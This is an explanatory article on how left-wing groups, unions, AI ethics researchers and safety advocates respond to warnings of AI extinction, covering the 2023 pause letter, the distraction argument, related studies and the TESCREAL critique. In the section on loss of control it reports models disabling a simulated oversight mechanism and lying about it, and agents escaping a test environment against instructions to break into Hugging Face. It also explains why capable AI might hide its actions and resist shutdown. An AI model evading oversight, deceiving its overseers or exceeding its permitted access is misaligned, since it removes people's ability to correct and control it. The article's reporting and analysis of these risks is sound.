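# The Political Left and Warnings of AI Extinction: Responses and Alliances

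## The camps, their terms and what they disagree about

Since 2023, AI researchers, including some at the leading companies, have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. Either outcome counts as an existential risk. The political left (socialists, unions, left-wing magazines and the progressive wing of parties such as the US Democrats) was already in dispute with the AI industry over surveillance, jobs and the wealth of its owners, and has responded to the warnings in conflicting ways. Leigh Phillips reports in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. That same month, the British socialist writer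 Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit".

### How AI could kill or disempower people

Nathan Robinson, an American left-wing publisher whom Phillips quotes, asks how AI would cause extinction, and whether a robot would set up a secret lab and make a virus. Researchers describe two routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control.

Misuse occurs when someone who wants to spread a disease or cripple a power grid, but lacks the skill, gets it from an AI system. The evidence for this risk is fairly concrete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Barrett (2026) writes in *Making Sense of AI Dread* that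 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report in September 2026 on criminals and state-backed groups that had used its models to design bombs and pathogens.

Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or never. The argument starts from how companies make these systems. Engineers run huge amounts of data through a network of connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. Engineers do not write the resulting behavior line by line, and although the model often works very well, they cannot fully predict what it will do.

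A trained system may therefore steer toward something its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Sometimes the makers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more correct. A system can also generalize badly from a sound reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or malicious. Its "goal" means the outcome toward which its behavior keeps tending.

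Missing a coin harms nobody, but a system capable enough to plan could be dangerous, because correction or shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal it had. It would therefore tend to conceal what it was doing and resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory cases that look like a crude version of this, in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. People would also have to give the system a means of acting, such as cloud servers, payment accounts or a role in the power grid. Companies have commercial reasons to do so, and safeguards take time.

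The most speculative step in the argument is the one from a system nobody can stop to human deaths. The usual reply to a question like Robinson's is that the system would use an engineered pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, the same weapons people fear in cases of misuse, and that it would have a motive because humans use resources it could use and might try to interfere. Disempowerment doesn't require this step, since people could stay alive while machines controlled the money and the servers and made the decisions.

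The two routes call for different policies. Against misuse, a company can screen its customers and train its models to refuse dangerous requests. Those measures do little about loss of control, which could begin inside the company before the product has any customers, so people who fear it want limits on building the systems as well as on selling them. The two routes can overlap, though. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues also mention a "passive" form, in which institutions rely on AI for so many decisions that humans gradually lose control. This form doesn't require a rogue machine, and it resembles older left-wing complaints about management by software.

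Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause loss of control, because agents lost track of long tasks and the worrying behavior seen in laboratories was rudimentary.

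Part of that judgment is now out of date. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet against explicit instructions, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident makes it hard to call evasion of oversight a laboratory curiosity, but it is weaker evidence for the argument as a whole. In Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here—and Progressives Must Confront It*, a progressive activist alarmed by the episode acknowledges that the agents were working on simulated hacking tasks when they strayed. Nothing indicates that OpenAI lost the ability to shut them down.

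### The parties

Safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is that advanced AI may escape human control or cause mass death. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to get elite institutions to take that risk seriously. The people whose careers this money started now work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A large share of the money and staff came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation. The Dossier, a newsletter openly hostile to the movement, says Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving has granted more than $12 million to one group, the Center for AI Safety.

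Many effective altruists also hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet, so on this view even a small cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh a great deal of good done now. Critics find this reasoning alarming, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres count effective altruism and longtermism among the ideologies they label TESCREAL. But people can fear extinction from AI without holding any of these views, because its first victims would be people who are alive now.

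AI ethics researchers study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor. Many of them argue that a focus on extinction takes attention and resources away from these harms, which is known as the distraction argument. In 2023 their split with safety advocates became a public quarrel over an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Technology critics overlap with these researchers but object to the power of technology companies itself. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of that power, helped launch a "People's AI Action Plan" with more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and other organizations to counter President Trump's AI agenda.

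Unions bring more people than either group of researchers can. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, represents more than 15 million workers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez of the California Labor Federation reminded politicians that union members knock on doors and make calls for Democratic candidates. Unions worry mainly about jobs. They also have some ties to the AI industry. The American Federation of Teachers, whose president has appeared beside Sanders to demand that people come before technology, received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*.

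The left-wing magazines depend on subscriptions and readers' donations, and they print opposing views. Some of their contributors regard extinction talk as "criti-hype", criticism that spreads a technology's inflated claims, while an activist writing in Common Dreams calls the AI race the most urgent threat humanity faces. Progressive legislators such as Sanders answer to voters and unions, and tend to discuss jobs, billionaires and extinction in the same speech.

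The companies that build AI systems also issue warnings about them. In September 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments to fund defenses against AI-driven cyberattacks. J. B. Branch of the watchdog Public Citizen replied, in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, that if the threat is serious enough to justify public money, it also justifies binding rules on the companies. Some people in the industry fund opposition to such rules. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology firms, the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman personally back a campaign fund called Leading the Future. The fund has targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored a bill requiring AI safety plans.

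| Party | Main worry | Usual demand | Money or members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | AI escapes control or causes mass death | Limits on building the most capable systems, up to a ban on superintelligence | Wealthy technology donors, effective altruists among them |
| AI ethics researchers | Discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor today | Audits, and liability for harm already done | Universities and foundations |
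| Technology critics | The power of technology companies | Binding rules that the industry does not write | Donations, and coalitions of advocacy groups |
| Unions | Lost jobs, and bosses who manage by software | A human in charge and a say for workers | Dues; over 15 million workers in the AFL-CIO's unions |
| Left-wing magazines | Corporate power; divided over extinction | Varies with the writer | Subscriptions and readers' donations |
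| Progressive legislators | Billionaires' control of AI, jobs and, for some, extinction | Moratoriums, bans and safety rules | Voters and union volunteers |
| AI companies | Losing the race to rivals or to China; for some executives, catastrophe too | A hand in writing the rules; public money for defense | Investors and customers |

The divisions in the table are less strict in practice. The Future of Life Institute, the safety group behind the 2023 letter, also campaigns on jobs. In its public appeal, it tells readers that AI companies want to replace them by selling their employers systems that do the same work faster and cheaper, and it lists mass unemployment alongside bioweapons and extinction. It has reason to bring up jobs, since the Seismic Foundation, another safety group, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

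### Four questions

Much of the argument between these parties goes wrong because people answer one question with evidence about another. There are four:

1. Capability: is AI very capable, or will it soon be?
2. Control: could it escape human control?
3. Sincerity: do the people who warn of this believe it?
4. Power: who should decide what happens with AI?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as elaborate autocomplete in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. If they are right, the fear of losing control of AI is unfounded, because a system that cannot plan or deceive cannot evade anyone. But their case depends on what AI can do, which can change from one year to the next.

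Seymour argues that the risk is bogus because the industry has made such claims as public relations for over a decade. That does not follow, because a salesman can exaggerate a danger that exists. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he insisted that his colleagues' fear was no marketing stunt, which is good evidence that some insiders mean what they say. But sincere people can be mistaken, and whether these insiders are right is a question for engineers.

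Barrett reads chief executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, distrusts them too, but she says in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the technology is dangerous even though nobody can really trust anything these billionaires say.

Views on who should have power over AI are the least tied to views on the other questions. Researchers at the AI Now Institute argue that the AI industry's current course will disenfranchise much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". People can share their view of who should be in charge whether or not they expect superintelligence next year. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress is less qualified to write the rules than the people building AI. In Common Dreams' *Advocates Say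 Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'*, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu replies that by this reasoning Congress could never regulate medicine or airplanes.

Suppose a nurse and union representative named Marta thinks AI is very capable, because she has watched it draft patient notes faster than the clerks it replaced. She doubts it will ever escape control, because she expects engineers to shut it down. She believes the people who warn of extinction are sincere, because her nephew works at an AI company and loses sleep over the risk. She wants elected governments and hospital staff, not the companies, to decide where AI is used. Safety advocates will find her complacent and readers of *The AI Con* will find her gullible, but she might still vote for the same bill as either group.

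### Agreeing on the rule and not the reason

Marta would be making what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), Sunstein asked how people who disagree about basic values manage to have laws at all. He answered that they settle on a particular result, with a modest reason for it, without agreeing on deeper reasons. For example, people may support protecting endangered species out of duty to nature or because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. They may want the law to protect unions because unions are democratic or because they keep industrial peace. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he adds that when an abstraction divides people, they move to something more particular.

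Sunstein had judges in mind, who must decide the case in front of them. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where one group of scholars worried about present harms and another about the long term. They thought it suited urgent issues on which neither side would soon win the argument. They suggested the two groups might agree on norms for publishing risky research, rules for military AI, defenses against disinformation, and protection of citizens from opaque systems that shape what they see and do. Activists and lawyers from both sides had already worked together on military AI for years.

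The camps can support the same bill without changing each other's minds about extinction. A hypothetical bill might bar hospitals from using an AI system that directs patient care unless outside inspectors have tested it and a trained employee on duty can shut it off. A safety advocate would like the off switch and the practice of inspecting AI before people depend on it. An AI ethics researcher would expect the inspectors to find out whether the system gives Black patients lower priority. A technology critic would be glad that the company no longer evaluates its own system. A hospital workers' union would support the staffing requirement because it means jobs.

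Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, and an amendment could break this one. If it let the company replace the employee with an automatic cutoff that inspectors certify as more reliable, the safety advocate might well accept, but the union would leave. Or the sponsors might plan to extend the bill to AI companies' own laboratories, and the industry might offer its support if they exempt internal testing. The union would lose nothing from that exemption, but the safety advocate would lose the part that matters most, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of an internal test. The drafters could avoid both fights by requiring only that hospitals use AI "responsibly", but Stix and Maas consider this the worst failure because the partners stop arguing about their differences and get no usable rule in return.

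## The 2023 pause letter and the reply from AI ethics researchers

The two research camps had a chance at an agreement of this kind in March 2023, but instead they quarreled over an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs would not stop on their own. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that the labs followed them. The signatories did not want to halt AI development in general, and OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4.

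Within days more than 2,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The total later passed 30,000. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared it before its planned release and pranksters had added names. Musk's signature was real, but it gave critics further grounds for criticism because his foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

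No leading lab paused. In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later drew on the pause letter for a bill to halt data center construction.

### What each side asked for

In its warning about machines with "human-competitive intelligence", the institute had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title compares language models to parrots because, according to the paper, they string words together without understanding them. The four did not want their work used to support the warning, and they responded on March 31 in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), Gebru's research organization.

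The ethics researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but complained that hype drowned them out. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust ChatGPT too much and to blame software for what its makers do. They said the letter ignored three harms: companies exploit workers and take other people's data, synthetic media spreads and reproduces oppression, and a few people gain more and more power. They blamed longtermism for the omission. They also noted that a footnote listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although eugenics had already done damage.

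Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This is a good practical objection, because inspectors cannot verify a pause without a measurable threshold, and the letter did not give one. She also said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

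The two lists of demands have more in common than the tone of the exchange suggests.

| Matter | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training larger systems | Stop for at least six months | No pause; regulate what companies build and how |
| AI-generated media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, so that people always know when they are seeing it |
| Harm from AI products | Liability | Builders answer for what their products put out |
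| Outside scrutiny | Audits and certification | Companies disclose training data and model design |
| Who decides | New regulators and independent experts, not "unelected tech leaders" | The people AI affects, not tech leaders or academics who depend on their money |
| Labor and data | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labor practices |
| Computing power | Track large concentrations of it | No demand |
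| Research | Public money for technical safety work | No demand |

The four overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda, and their demands for watermarks and liability apply to products already on sale. The criticism was fair on labor and data, because the letter doesn't mention the workers traumatized by filtering AI output or the artists whose work companies took.

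Neither side's main demand addressed the other's main worry. A pause would not have helped those workers and artists, because the products would have stayed on the market, and a disclosure rule would have let a lab train anything it liked as long as it published the details.

Even so, both could have signed a call for watermarks, liability and a regulator. Sunstein's advice would have been to leave out the reasons, but the institute put its reasons first. Anyone who signed to support watermarks also endorsed a passage about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, on a page with Musk's name on it. The institute said it was fine that its signatories did not all agree with it "a hundred percent", but this did little to reassure people who thought the reasons themselves were harmful.

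The footnote that cites Stochastic Parrots also cites an attempt to connect the two concerns. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that existing AI could affect the risk of extinction from other sources without ever becoming superintelligent. For example, a fake video could worsen a standoff between nuclear powers. On this view, someone who works on synthetic media is also working on existential risk, whatever they think of digital minds.

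### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, May 30, 2023). Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. In the press release, though not in the statement, the center also called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing.

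The statement's signatories shared a fear but committed to no measure, the reverse of the agreements Sunstein described. The head of an AI company could therefore sign it and continue training models.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In June the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to build AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of rules. At a conference the same month, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had switched from praising AI to warning about it.

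Some in the industry agreed with the critics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that speculation about the future was crowding them out. Anyone who claims that extinction talk serves the companies has to explain why Meta, a very large one, wanted less of it.

### The distraction argument

Clegg and Gebru wanted very different things, but both relied on the distraction argument. It has three premises:

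1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise have gone to harms AI already does.

If all three hold, people who warn of extinction are hurting the people AI already harms, even if they mean well. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine this argument most fully, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and find it largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but readers can check their reasoning.

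The first premise is true of institutions, since a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a limited budget. But the share of attention that goes to AI can grow, so a hearing on extinction may replace one on crop insurance rather than one on facial recognition.

The second premise is about cause and effect. Critics say that extinction talk has brought in investment and put executives at the center of policy debates. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, and that executives have dominated debates over many industries without talk of extinction. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. This reply answers a claim about hype better than it answers the premise, because extinction talk did take up newspaper space and officials' time in 2023, whoever gained from it.

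Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Funding for AI ethics also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its 2021 grant. None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction warnings, and the order might have been stronger or the grant larger. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some tradeoffs are real, since removing biased data from a training set, for example, may do nothing about loss of control.

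Calling extinction warnings a "distraction" also assumes that the risk is small. If AI had a serious chance of killing everyone, working to prevent that would be worthwhile even if other causes got less attention. The argument therefore works only for people who already think the risk is small. Whether the warnings distract people is not evidence about the size of the risk, so a safety advocate who proved that nobody had been distracted would still have to show that the risk is large.

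### A test on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction talk changes what ordinary people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers divided each sample into four groups. One read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

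In the first experiment people then rated what AI could do, in the second how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter, and in the third all three. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose, though it should have fallen if the distraction argument held for individuals. The rise was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, where it might have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

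The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same adjustment, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one. The 0.42-point difference therefore seems to have been due to chance, though the third experiment does not entirely rule out a real effect.

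A safety advocate wrote in the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the experiments showed the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Her caution is right, partly because the experiments measured responses to five headlines in one sitting rather than to months of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. A person can give both extinction and biased hiring software a nine, but an editor with one front page has to pick a story. The main worry about the press is that a story on extinction will displace one on bias without readers noticing.

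*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same gap is wider for institutions, because the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. For example, a foundation with $10 million for work on AI might move $4 million to research on loss of control because new applicants made a good case, even if its board worried more than ever about biased software. A survey of the board would find no distraction, even though the groups that used to get the $4 million had lost it.

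Influence over institutions also doesn't depend on winning over the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilize people for long, while concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs or mental health. If they are right, safety advocates owe much of their influence to donors, experts and officials, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. The best version of the distraction argument concerns these groups. Testing it would require comparing records of grants, hearings and staff time before and after 2023 with an estimate of what would have happened anyway.

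### Who writes papers with whom

Publication records show which AI safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that were not really about either. That left 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between the fields, with only 9.5 percent using terms from both lists. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers.

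Their main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. If specialists from the two fields teamed up at random, the figure would be around half, so the divide is real, but it is narrower than it sounds. Among those 4,564 authors, 51 percent had used terms from both lists, and the percentages for each field suggest that the calculation leaves out every collaboration involving one of them. If so, the 83.1 percent shows only that authors who used terms from a single list mostly worked with others who used the same list.

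The 51 percent may be inflated. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so one paper on that subject could make its author count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appear in 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration comes from a handful of prolific people, as in other academic networks. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5 percent if the labels made no difference. Only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are that closely connected, so by this measure ethics researchers are even farther from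 one another than from safety researchers.

Co-authorship measures reasonably well who works together, but it is a poor measure of who reads whose work. The study also excludes journals and papers that never went to a conference, and it cannot show whether money for one field was taken from the other.

### Whether there are two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think the picture of two camps is part of the problem. In the stereotype, the "Ethics" camp cares about bias and inequality and thinks AI is overhyped, while the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction, believes the hype and follows effective altruism. They argue that many people fit neither description. Open-source developers, security professionals and people outside the rich countries have concerns of their own, and the left and the right are each divided over whether to take the risk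 of uncontrollable AI seriously. The labels are also misleading, because "near-term" harms such as discrimination will last a long time, and an arrest based on a faulty face match is also a safety problem.

Bristow and colleagues also find a good deal of common ground between the two sides. Both think technology companies do not take responsibility seriously enough, want regulation, and expect flaws to be harder to fix once built in. Bristow and colleagues fear that if people still split into camps, AI will become another culture war and the companies will face divided critics.

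This corrective is useful, and the large mixed group in Roytburg and Miller's data supports it, but the disagreement remains. Bristow and colleagues say that one root of it is how likely people think AI is to escape control, and that this estimate shapes much else, including people's views on where the money should go and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Four people who think the chance is negligible would not have signed a letter about losing control of civilization, even if they had got on well with its organizers.

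Safety advocates could have offered AI ethics researchers better terms. Bristow and colleagues report that some of these researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real, because it makes their products sound powerful and attracts investors and recruits. Safety advocates can admit this without losing anything. The Future of Life Institute changed its approach somewhat in October 2023, when it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group. The letter proposed three specific US policies, and its title named both present harms and emerging threats.

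## The TESCREAL critique of the ideas and money behind AI safety

The four ethics researchers blamed longtermism for what the pause letter left out, but their one-page reply was too short to argue the point. Gebru made the full case in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, written with Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They argue that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, because seven overlapping ideologies made it a goal, and that followers of these ideologies still supply much of the money and staff behind it.

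They combined the initials of the seven into TESCREAL to save words. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres says the drafts had become unmanageable because, for instance, whenever they mentioned the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, they had to explain again that he was a transhumanist, had been an Extropian and had helped to found longtermism. The definitions below follow Globaia's digest of the paper.

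| Ideology | Central belief | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957; a movement formed in the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, through technology and free markets | The Extropy Institute, 1988–2006 |
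| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon bring change too fast for people to comprehend | Ray Kurzweil's books; Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and uploaded minds should spread through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better and to spot their own biases | LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009 |
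| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who could ever live would live then | Oxford philosophers, late 2010s |

### From the Extropians to OpenAI

The historical claims are the best-supported part of the argument. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active in the Extropian movement in the 1990s. Bostrom's institute at Oxford later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Goertzel, who had also taken part in the movement, co-wrote the first book on AGI.

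The same circles helped start the AI companies. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres points to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. Musk had invested in DeepMind too, and after Google bought it he helped found OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff then left to start Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. He had gone into finance to earn money for effective altruist causes. Even Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a friendly critique of safety advocates, says the "doomer" canon inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

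Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but calls the profit motive "only part of the picture". Profit may now be the larger part. Fear and hope about superintelligence help explain why a few people started OpenAI in 2015, when AGI was a fringe ambition, but they explain much less about why Microsoft later invested $13 billion in it.

### The link to eugenics

Gebru says the connection to eugenics interested her most and was more direct than she expected. She and Torres distinguish two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to breed a better population by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and others to have fewer. The second wave began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering made it possible to imagine altering individuals directly. Its supporters said people should choose the changes for themselves. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", and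 transhumanism is a version of it. Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

They then argue that the old attitudes came along with the idea. Bostrom once wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are "more stupid" than white people. According to Torres, he later apologized for a slur in the message but did not retract the claim. His 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have too many children. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people in which, according to a former member of the movement, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points.

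*The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page where Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper, says that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It says this results in systems that harm marginalized groups, and that the people building them use talk of "safety" to avoid being held to account.

This step is much weaker than the ones before it. The Huxley connection is real, and ranking races by intelligence is reason enough to avoid the people who do it. But a company can underpay the workers who filter its chatbot's output just to save money. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the present dangers of AI rest on "very old ideas", among them colonization and "maximizing profit", and those would be enough to explain the dangers without eugenics. It also matters whether a government sterilizes people or a patient chooses a treatment. Torres replies that a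 liberal program would end up restricting freedom in practice, which may be true of enhancement but has little bearing on language models.

An idea's origin does not show that it is false, either. Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, was a eugenicist, yet AI ethics researchers use significance tests he popularized to show that software discriminates. Likewise, whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off depends on how such systems behave, not on who first warned of it.

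In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres answers that the framework is about "root causes", the reasons companies are racing to build AGI. That is a fair defense of the paper as history, but it does not address whether AGI can be controlled, so a reader who accepts every claim about Bostrom still does not know whether to worry.

### Whether the builders and the doomsayers share a project

Gebru calls the promise of an AI utopia and the warning of an AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". On this account, Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI would kill everyone, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks building it is a moral duty, want the same future of posthumans in space and disagree only about the odds of surviving to reach it. Gebru adds that both views are flattering to the same people, because they imply that only those people can build a good AI or guard against a bad one. She cites Musk, who signed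 the pause letter and then announced his own AI company.

Torres thinks the shared vision is dangerous because it weighs vast numbers of possible future people against those alive today. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would then save 10<sup>46</sup> of them on average, so helping the 1.3 billion people in severe poverty today would matter very little by comparison. Someone who took this reasoning literally could justify almost anything. Torres's main example is Yudkowsky, who has endorsed military strikes on data centers even at the risk of nuclear war. When asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough should survive to rebuild the population.

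Ozy Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people would find strange, and compares the two men to Democrats and Republicans. A medieval peasant would correctly notice that both parties believe in voting and free speech, but the parties still disagree about a great deal.

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen matters more to legislators than the assumptions the two share. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped indefinitely, and Andreessen pays for campaigns against legislators who regulate it. Torres can answer, in the words of DAIR's page, that their visions of the future are "more or less identical", but legislators have to vote on what companies may do next year.

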